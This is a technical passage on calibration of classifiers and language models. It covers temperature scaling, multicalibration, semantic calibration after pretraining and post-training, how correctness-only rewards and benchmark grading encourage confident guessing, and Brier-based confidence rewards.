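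Later proofs are closer to real training, but still not very close. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace the unlimited data with a finite sample and the abstract complexity measure with a standard penalty on the squared size of the fitted function. They bound the smooth calibration error on new data by a term that depends on the penalty and on how well the optimizer did, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows. For kernel methods, which predict from similarity to the training examples, they also checked the assumption that the corrected model stays in the family. It holds for one common kernel when the input is a single number, but fails for the same kernel with several inputs and for the popular Gaussian kernel, where they could prove only a weaker bound. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform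 convergence of the smooth calibration error*, derive conditions for boosted decision trees and two-layer neural networks. Modern networks are much deeper, so the explanation for them remains heuristic.

### Low training loss and high test loss

All of these explanations require the loss on new cases to be low, but the optimizer uses only the loss on the training cases. In 2017 the gap between the two was large. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The average confidence of LeNet, an old design with 5 layers, closely matched its accuracy. A ResNet with 110 layers was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

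They traced much of this to what happens late in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident about them. That confidence is justified on the training set but not on new pictures, where the log loss rises. In one run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse.

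Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended, is itself a post-processing rule. It takes the numbers that the network computes just before converting them to probabilities and divides them all by a constant, the temperature, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out data. With two classes, a temperature of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.7 into 0.60. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does too. Adjusting this one number fixed most of the problem on most of their datasets, which is strong evidence that ordinary training had left an easy correction undone.

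This limits the claim that good training removes easy corrections, but it is consistent with the theorem, which implies that such a network must be miscalibrated on new data. Błasiok and colleagues argue that recent models avoid this miscalibration because they train on so much data that training loss and test loss are nearly the same, especially when a model sees each example only once, as many language models do. Several studies have found such models well calibrated, which fits this account.

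Berta and colleagues tested what happens when models still make many passes over a small dataset. They trained two kinds of image network for 300 passes, ten times on each of three datasets, and kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on held-out pictures. Temperature scaling still improved the log loss significantly, so choosing the version by a proper loss on unseen data had not fully calibrated the networks. Temperature scaling also helped on most of the larger datasets in a benchmark of tables of numbers and categories.

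Calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times during training, so the version of the model with the lowest total is a compromise. Berta and colleagues got better results by choosing the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling and then correcting its overconfidence. That version usually comes later in training and is more overconfident. They prove that the same conflict between the two errors occurs in a simple model of logistic regression. In that setting, confidence is the overall size of the weights, and expertise depends only on their direction. Calibration requires confidence to equal expertise, but nothing in training forces them to match.

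The optimizer also affects calibration, even when the loss and the family of models stay the same. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained 101-layer networks from scratch on small images and found them miscalibrated after standard training. When they made the final layer learn more slowly than the rest, with the same log loss, the same training data and no extra parameters, the networks were accurate and well calibrated. Temperature scaling amounts to rescaling that final layer, so the standard network could already represent the correction. This is some evidence against the idea that an optimizer will find any easy correction the network can represent, at least when training data are limited.

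### Corrections that need the input

Someone who can see the input may easily improve even a perfectly calibrated predictor. Suppose the classifier now outputs 0.6 for the X-rays it used to rate at 0.7. Half of them come from a hospital where 90% of such X-rays show fractures, and half from a hospital where 30% do. The overall rate is 60%, so the predictor is calibrated, and no rule that uses only the output 0.6 can lower its Brier loss of 0.24. A predictor that also uses the hospital's name could output 0.9 or 0.3, which would reduce the average loss to 0.15.

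Multicalibration covers such cases with a stronger requirement: the predictor must be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as the patients of each hospital or the women over 60. Computer scientists introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness, along with an algorithm that finds miscalibrated groups and corrects them one at a time. The 2023 theorem extends to this setting if the correction can depend on the input as well as the output. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) generalizes that version to many classes and applies it to language models (see the next section).

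Training alone can also produce multicalibration, at least in theory. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a result about all the groups that a small network with k nodes can pick out. A larger network with the lowest squared loss for its size has a multicalibration error of at most √α on these groups, for all but at most (k+2)/α sizes. If k is 98 and the permitted error is 0.1, there are at most 10,000 exceptional sizes.

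The argument resembles the one about adding layers. If a network is miscalibrated on some group, attaching the small k-node network that picks out the group makes it possible to correct the error. This adds k+2 nodes and lowers the loss by at least the square of the error. So the best network of a given size can be badly miscalibrated only if slightly larger networks have a much lower loss. Because the squared loss lies between 0 and 1, only a limited number of such drops can occur as networks grow. The proof is more useful than earlier results because it does not require the network's predictions to be close to the true probabilities. But it assumes unlimited data and a nearly perfect optimizer, and the paper warns against concluding that "fairness comes for free".

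Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how often ordinary training is enough in practice. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. On tables of personal data, such as income and credit records, the algorithms did not reduce the worst-group calibration error of simple neural networks. They did help models that started out poorly calibrated, and large image and language models. The algorithms were sensitive to their settings, and older methods that ignore the groups sometimes did nearly as well.

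These results apply only to the groups that someone has listed. As Hansen and colleagues note, one can nearly always find a group on which an imperfect predictor is miscalibrated, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. But identifying that group may be as hard as the original task, and correcting the predictor's errors there could mean making the predictor perfect.

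## How often a language model gives an answer and how often it is right

A fracture classifier outputs one probability per X-ray, so anyone with the diagnoses can check it. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then for the token after that. If the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter is a forecast. But a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each string has its own probability, which is not the overall probability that the model will answer Paris.

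In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, are usually calibrated about the meanings of their answers if they answer without reasoning first. There is no obvious reason to expect this, because the training loss doesn't refer to what an answer means. The paper's proposed explanation extends the link between calibration and post-processing from classifiers to whole answers.

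### Fifty answers sorted by meaning

The researchers put five worked examples in front of each question and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Then they grouped the answers by meaning. For trivia, a second language model judged whether two answers agreed, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" went in the same group. For maths, comparing the final numbers or formulas was enough.

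The largest group counts as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 samples counts as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated in this sense if the largest group is right 70% of the time across all the questions where it has a 70% share. Keeling and Street saw no explanation of why counts like these should track confidence, and the theory below is an attempt to explain it.

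The smaller the sample, the more the largest group's share of it tends to exceed the model's probability of giving that answer. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger group averages 62% of ten samples and 56% of fifty. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that calibration improved as they raised the number of samples from 5 to 25, with most of the gain coming by about ten.

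### When reweighting the answers cannot help

Suppose the top group is right on only 60% of the questions where its share is 70%. Making every answer in that group a little less likely on those questions would then lower the log loss. The correction multiplies the probability of each string in the group by the same factor, eᵗ, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The ratio between the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" stays the same, but answers that mean Paris become less likely relative to answers that mean Rome.

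If the group's share is c and it is right on a fraction a of these questions, the correction changes the average log loss by

log(1 − c + ceᵗ) − at.

This expression is zero at t = 0, where its slope is c − a. It is convex, so no value of t lowers the loss when c = a. If c and a differ, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor is about 0.64, which reduces the share to 60% and lowers the log loss by 0.023 per question.

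*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves this for the model as a whole. A model is calibrated about its top answers if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its log loss, where t may differ for each level of confidence. The proof works for any way of grouping answers, whether by meaning or by first letter. A second version shows that if a model is nearly calibrated, these corrections can lower its log loss only slightly.

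As with the X-rays, it is the data that recommend the correction, not the model's own probabilities.

### What a model has to predict before it writes

A classifier can replace 0.7 with 0.6 at its output. A language model has no output for "the chance that I will say Paris", so it has to make the same change through its choice of tokens. The paper works out how. The probability of each candidate for the next token gets multiplied by

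1 + (eᵗ − 1)g,

and the results are rescaled. Here g is the chance that the answer will end up in the top group if that token comes next.

With the same factor of 0.64, if starting with "Paris" guarantees an answer in the Paris group, g is 1 and the probability of "Paris" is multiplied by 0.64. If starting with "Rome" rules that group out, g is 0 and the multiplier is 1. Starting with "It's" leaves the chance of a Paris answer unchanged at 70%, so the multiplier is 0.75. Rescaling cancels this exactly, which leaves "It's" as likely as before.

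A network can apply the rule without knowing the right answer, but it needs its own starting confidence and a running estimate of where its answer is heading. The researchers conjecture that if a model can easily predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone, then training will have found any such correction that lowers the loss, and the model will be calibrated. Only part of this argument has been proved.

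| Link in the argument | What the proofs cover | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its top answers lowers the log loss | All of it | Nothing |
| Reweighting is easy for a model that can predict its own answers | A small circuit can compute the new token probabilities from those predictions | That training can learn such a circuit |
| Training leaves no easy gains | A weaker result, about the best networks of most sizes | That real language models come out this way |

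The researchers point out two limits to their argument. First, it applies only to the top group. They don't expect models to be calibrated over every possible answer at once, because that would require too many corrections for training to learn. Second, the argument assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, so a base model could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, without contradicting the theory.

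To be multicalibrated across kinds of question, such as trivia and maths, a model must also be able to identify each question's kind. That seems easy for a language model.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions meant to be hard for language models). The researchers prompted the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in maths only, a chain of thought followed by an answer. They measured calibration error as a smoothed average of the gap between the top group's share and how often that group was right.

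Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate models did not appear to be better calibrated. A model that knows little can still be calibrated if it gives many different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, on the questions it gets wrong. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size, so this result may be specific to this way of measuring confidence.

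Post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, did worse. Many were overconfident. The errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct give an idea of the differences:

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
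| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 are somewhat suspect. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed the fraction of questions it gets wrong, so an error of 0.947 implies that the top answer was right at most about 5% of the time. Reply format may explain some of this low accuracy. Qwen models in particular sometimes reasoned when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers had to discard short-style maths replies longer than 15 characters. If other replies without a readable answer were kept, these numbers overstate the miscalibration. The post-trained models were also better calibrated than the base models when both reasoned, so post-training does not make calibration worse in every setting.

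A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B is more informative because it separates two kinds of post-training. The first version is the base model, and the second was trained further on example replies using log loss. The third was made by training the second with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is expected from the theory, because its argument requires log loss and DPO does not use a proper loss.

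Three versions of one model are thin evidence, but *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same split when it trained Qwen3-4B in different ways on identical data. Training on example answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, made calibration worse. The starting point was a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been through post-training, so it seems that a further round of log loss can produce good calibration even then. (Why rewards favour certainty is the subject of the next section.)

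*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that post-trained models were worse calibrated than base models with or without the special chat template normally used for their input. This suggests that chat formatting does not explain the difference. The paper asked models for their confidence, a different measure from sampling.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, studied single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. Many post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter whatever the question. Among reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, the letter probabilities collapsed in the same way in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

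Lamb and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of samples giving each answer was poorly calibrated on two sets of questions that the models had to answer from memory, but already well calibrated when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Tuning a single temperature on held-out questions and applying it to every token improved calibration on the memory questions and beat two methods with many more adjustable parameters. Training had therefore left an easily corrected error in these models, as it had in the overconfident image classifiers of 2017.

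### Why reasoning leaves base models underconfident

In the table, letting a base model reason before it answers raises its calibration error from around 0.02 to around 0.2, and the model becomes underconfident. The same models are calibrated on the same maths questions when they answer immediately, so the subject itself doesn't explain the error.

Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought arrive at 42, and the other 20 contain various mistakes and arrive at a dozen different numbers. The model's confidence in 42 is the share of chains that reach it, which is 60%. But on GSM8K, the most common answer after reasoning is almost always right, even when it has only a weak plurality, so answers with 60% confidence are right close to 100% of the time.

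If 42 is the right answer, 60% is a good estimate of how often a single chain gets the question right. It is too low only as an estimate of the probability that the vote is right. On a trivia question, voting doesn't offer the same protection against errors, because the 50 samples all draw on the same patchy memory and a wrong answer can easily be the most common one.

This underconfidence means that log loss could be much lower. If the top answer were right every time it had a 60% share, raising that share to 80% would reduce the loss by about 0.29 per question, more than ten times the reduction in the Paris example. The conjecture explains why training doesn't make this improvement. To favour chains that end in 42, the model would have to predict from the first word that most of its chains will end there, and on a hard problem it can't predict that without doing the reasoning. Chains of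 thought are useful because they reach answers the model could not have given immediately, and the mechanism for calibration fails for the same reason.

By the time the model writes its answer, its token probabilities show almost no uncertainty. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined chains of reasoning from small models that ended in a minority answer. In the median case, the model still favored that answer over the nearest alternative by odds of at least about 780 million to one. The paper infers that the uncertainty lies in which chain the model happens to write. Using the final token's probability as the model's confidence would miss that uncertainty.

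The Apple researchers also tested their condition directly, by checking whether models could predict their own answers. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They added a LoRA adapter to each, which is a small set of extra weights trained while the original network stays fixed. The adapter learned to output, immediately after the question, the final answers that the model had given in 50 samples. For the chain-of-thought style, this meant giving the final answer without writing out the reasoning first.

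They scored each adapter on held-out questions by how far its log loss exceeded the entropy of the model's own answers, which is the lowest possible loss. They tested three answer styles per model, for 15 cases in total. The model was well calibrated when the adapter came close to the minimum. The cases with large gaps and large calibration errors were the chain-of-thought ones and the one where the smallest model answered in sentences.

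The last of these is the most interesting, because the condition and calibration both failed there without any reasoning. Otherwise the correlation comes largely from the difference between reasoning and not reasoning, and reasoning might affect calibration for some other reason. Still, the test is attractive because it never uses the correct answers, so it can predict whether a model will be calibrated on questions that nobody has marked yet.

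*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of reasoning models and found signs, within the first few tokens of reasoning, of whether the final answer would be right. The signal remained after controlling for the difficulty of the problem. This result is compatible with the explanation, because the correction requires knowing which answer a chain of reasoning will reach, not just whether it will probably succeed. A model could have a fair idea of its chances on a problem and still be unable to steer its first words towards 42.

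### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Müller and colleagues concluded instead that agreement among sampled answers stays well calibrated through many steps of reasoning. They sampled ten long answers to each prompt from seven sets of maths and science questions. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the answers averaged about 2,400 tokens.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. The experiment left out base models because they followed the long-form instructions too poorly, so it doesn't test the finding about them. On multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately as right or wrong, which gives a different kind of share. One of the main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even when a model is badly underconfident. If shares of 40%, 60% and 80% go with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 100%, the correlation is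 1, although every share is too low. The calibration plots are better evidence, and they suggest that post-trained models can reason at length without losing calibration. The theory allows for this, since it doesn't predict whether models will be calibrated in that case.

Other studies from 2026 found the opposite error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that agreement among samples only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was correct. On GPQA, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested small models on hard science questions. The answers with the highest agreement were right 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model. The Llama model was right more often on the questions where its samples agreed least.

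A plausible explanation for these results is that wrong chains of reasoning scatter across many answers on some tasks and converge on one answer on others. In grade-school maths, a slip can lead to almost any number, so the right answer can be the most common even with a modest share. A hard multiple-choice question has few options, and the same mistake may repeatedly lead the model to one of them. A large share for that option then shows that the model makes the mistake reliably. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested whether such concentrated errors make voting less useful. The result was in that direction, but only at p = 0.10, and the paper treats it as supporting evidence rather than confirmation.

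## Models rewarded only for correct answers

After pretraining, many developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning on questions that a program can mark. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Take a model that gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, and suppose it is calibrated, so that A is right on 60% of such questions. If it writes A with probability π, its average reward is

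0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π.

If a model believes with probability 0.6 that A is correct, writing A 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.52, and writing it every time earns 0.60. A belief of 0.6 therefore recommends an output of 1. Minimizing expected absolute error gives the same result, because the average reward is 1 minus the expected absolute error of π, the probability of writing A.

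Training moves the output in small steps towards the value with the best expected score. If training can adjust only the log-odds of A, each step under log loss is proportional to 0.6 − π, so the output settles at 0.6. Under the correctness reward, each step is proportional to 0.2π(1 − π), which is positive for every π between 0 and 1, so the output keeps rising towards certainty.

The marking program doesn't use the model's probabilities, so strictly speaking the case for the change comes from the data. But a calibrated model's own probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so they support the same change.

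### Why the output stops reporting a belief

A model rewarded only for correct answers maximizes its expected reward by writing A every time, whether its belief in A is 0.51 or 0.99. After enough training, repeated sampling shows which answer the model favours but not how strongly. The strength of its belief may still affect other behaviour, such as how it bets.

In practice, training may stop short of certainty. Some developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With this penalty, the odds of A in the best output are the starting odds times e^(0.2/β). If β = 0.1, the odds go from 1.5 to about 11, a probability of 0.92. This probability varies with the model's belief but doesn't equal it.

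### When a guess beats "I don't know"

A model can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring discourages this and so helps explain why models state plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

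If a model has no idea which date is right, a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct and earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Whatever the model believes, some answer has a positive chance of being right, so giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses scores higher on these nine. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

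The claim about scores is a theorem, but the claim that leaderboards keep real models guessing depends on what developers do. The survey of benchmarks makes that second claim plausible but doesn't test it.

The paper has a separate explanation for the falsehoods of base models, which have had no reward training. It compares a base model's error rate when generating text with its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid, where half are true and half are random errors. If the model is roughly calibrated and possible errors far outnumber valid responses, the first rate will be at least about twice the second. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to sort. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that avoided these errors would be miscalibrated, in the sense that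 a simple rescaling of its probabilities would lower its log loss.

This result assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth apart from the source of the text. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are not in Wikipedia.

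### Setting a price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points, and a wrong answer a penalty of t/(1−t), with the threshold t written into the question. A model that believes its answer with probability p then expects

p − (1−p)t/(1−t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score for answering at belief 0.6 | Better choice |
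|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT already used penalties like these. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in every question of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the threshold is hidden, models that answer more often do better under small penalties and models that abstain more often do better under large ones, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. If it is stated, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when p exceeds t. An auditor can test for this policy by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

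A single reply is still weak evidence of the model's belief. At a threshold of 0.5, the model in the example answers A every time, and at 0.75 it never answers. Kalai and colleagues also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since some errors are worse than others and people can hedge or leave out doubtful details. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" whenever the search fails.

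### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, already penalizes errors. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. The November figures below are from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

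| Model | Reasoning effort | Month (2026) | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | October | 4% |

These companies compete on largely the same benchmarks, so right-or-wrong marking cannot by itself explain a range from 4% to 59%. Developers evidently have some control over guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rate of 11%, even led Artificial Analysis's overall index in late October, although that index includes AA-Omniscience and so gives models some credit for not guessing. The rate can also change quickly: in September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

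A model can have a high guessing rate and still score well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. The guessing rate also includes sensible guesses that turn out wrong. Under this scoring, a model with a belief of 0.6 in each of its answers should answer every question, and its guessing rate would be 100%.

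### Adding a proper score for stated confidence

Another repair leaves the answer alone and gives the model a separate place to report its belief. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer, and subtract the Brier loss of q from the reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is c − (q − c)². For an answer that the model believes with probability p, the expected reward is

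p − [p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the most likely answer still earns the most. In the example, answering A with a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and answering B with 0.4 earns 0.16. Training still pushes the model towards writing A every time, but it now also pushes the stated confidence towards 0.6.

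This reward is closely related to the threshold penalties. If we multiply the scores for threshold t by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If we then draw t at random between 0 and 1 and count the answer only when q is above t, the average score is qc − q²/2, exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Stating a confidence of 0.6 therefore amounts to answering at every threshold below 0.6 and abstaining above it.

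Not every proper loss works here. With log loss in place of the Brier loss, a model that believes A at 0.6 and says so expects a reward of 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's belief in A is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper loss avoids this problem if the reward for being right is large enough, and for the Brier loss a reward of 1 is enough.

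This failure occurred in a toy task where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but could also give an invalid answer. With log loss, the model learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier loss, its accuracy was 34% and its calibration error was 0.02. On real questions, the log-loss version did not fail this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

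### Questions with missing paragraphs

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a number for its confidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

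| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

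On HotpotQA, the added term lowered accuracy by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. The gain over the second model is much smaller, but using the second model requires training and running two large networks.

The model trained only on correctness has a calibration error of 0.37, exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. Its error of 0.46 on the other sets fits the same pattern. Its reward never depended on its stated confidence, which the researchers obtained only by adding a request for it at the end of the reply. The base model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, even though sampled answers from base models are usually well calibrated. So this experiment is better evidence that the Brier term teaches a model to state its confidence than that the correctness reward destroys an existing ability.

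The reward affects calibration more than the written analysis does. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the Brier term to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

They also tried rewarding abstention, with 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's belief that its answer is right is above one half. Accuracy was 62.1%, but the calibration error was 0.31. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this model was told never to abstain during the test and was then assessed on a confidence that its training had not rewarded. Damani and colleagues object more generally to such rewards because a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting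 them and so never learn to solve them. This objection applies to training, whereas Kalai and colleagues mainly propose changing tests.

The Brier term also reduced calibration error on maths problems, from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped less with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23. All the models trained this way had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

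The average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On those questions, the model's confidence in several incompatible answers could add up to more than 1, which would make its beliefs inconsistent. Averages can also make a bad method look good. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its confidence was 85 to 100% on every question and it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

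### Later ways to train the confidence

Several papers from 2026 build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps correctness minus the Brier loss and adds a confidence that the model outputs for its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that expressing confidence in words has its own drawbacks, and replaces the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a single reply is either right or wrong and so gives a noisy signal about a probability such as 0.6. The method samples several replies to each question and estimates the probability as the share that are right. Each reply's target confidence is a weighted average of this share and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If six of ten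 replies are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.8 for the right replies and 0.3 for the wrong ones. These targets average 0.6 over the ten replies, and the paper proves that such a mixture leaves the best confidence for the question as a whole unchanged under every strictly proper loss.

When the options are fixed, changing the reward can repair the output probabilities themselves. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open-source program in which the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. The reward is correctness minus the probability the model gave to that option. In the two-answer example, the standard update, which treats this reward as a fixed number, moves the log-odds of A in proportion to (0.6 − π)π(1 − π). This removes the push towards certainty, and the output settles at 0.6, as it would under the Brier loss. Anyone who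 wants as many correct answers as possible can still choose the most probable option afterwards.

When developers know the right option, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends training directly on a proper score, which reaches the same result with less noise. Rewarding only correct answers is useful when developers learn only whether the chosen option was right, as when a company forwards a message to one department and never finds out which other department could have handled it. For free-form answers after long reasoning, Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer, so their model states its confidence in just one.

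## Averaging several models or several answers

Suppose three models put the chance of rain at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. If it rains, their Brier losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22, while the average forecast's loss is 0.16. If it stays dry, the mean loss is 0.42 and the average forecast's loss is 0.36. In either case, the average forecast's loss is 0.06 lower than the models' mean loss.

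Something similar holds for any set of predictions. If p̄ is the average of M predictions p_i, and y is 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather, then

(y − p̄)² = (1/M) Σ(y − p_i)² − (1/M) Σ(p_i − p̄)².

The last term is the variance of the predictions, here (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. It doesn't contain y, so we know the gain before we know the weather. The identity follows from writing y − p_i as (y − p̄) + (p̄ − p_i), squaring it, and averaging over i. The cross terms cancel because the differences from the average add up to zero.

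But the first model's belief recommends against the average. Under its probability of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.09 for stating 0.9 and 0.18 for stating the average, 0.6.

### What the average is guaranteed to beat

The identity compares the average with a member picked at random. The first model's calculation compares the average with the first model. Both can be right, as the expected losses show:

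| Belief used for the estimate | That model's own forecast | The average | A random member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

All three beliefs rank the average above a random member, by 0.06. None of them ranks it above the model's own forecast.

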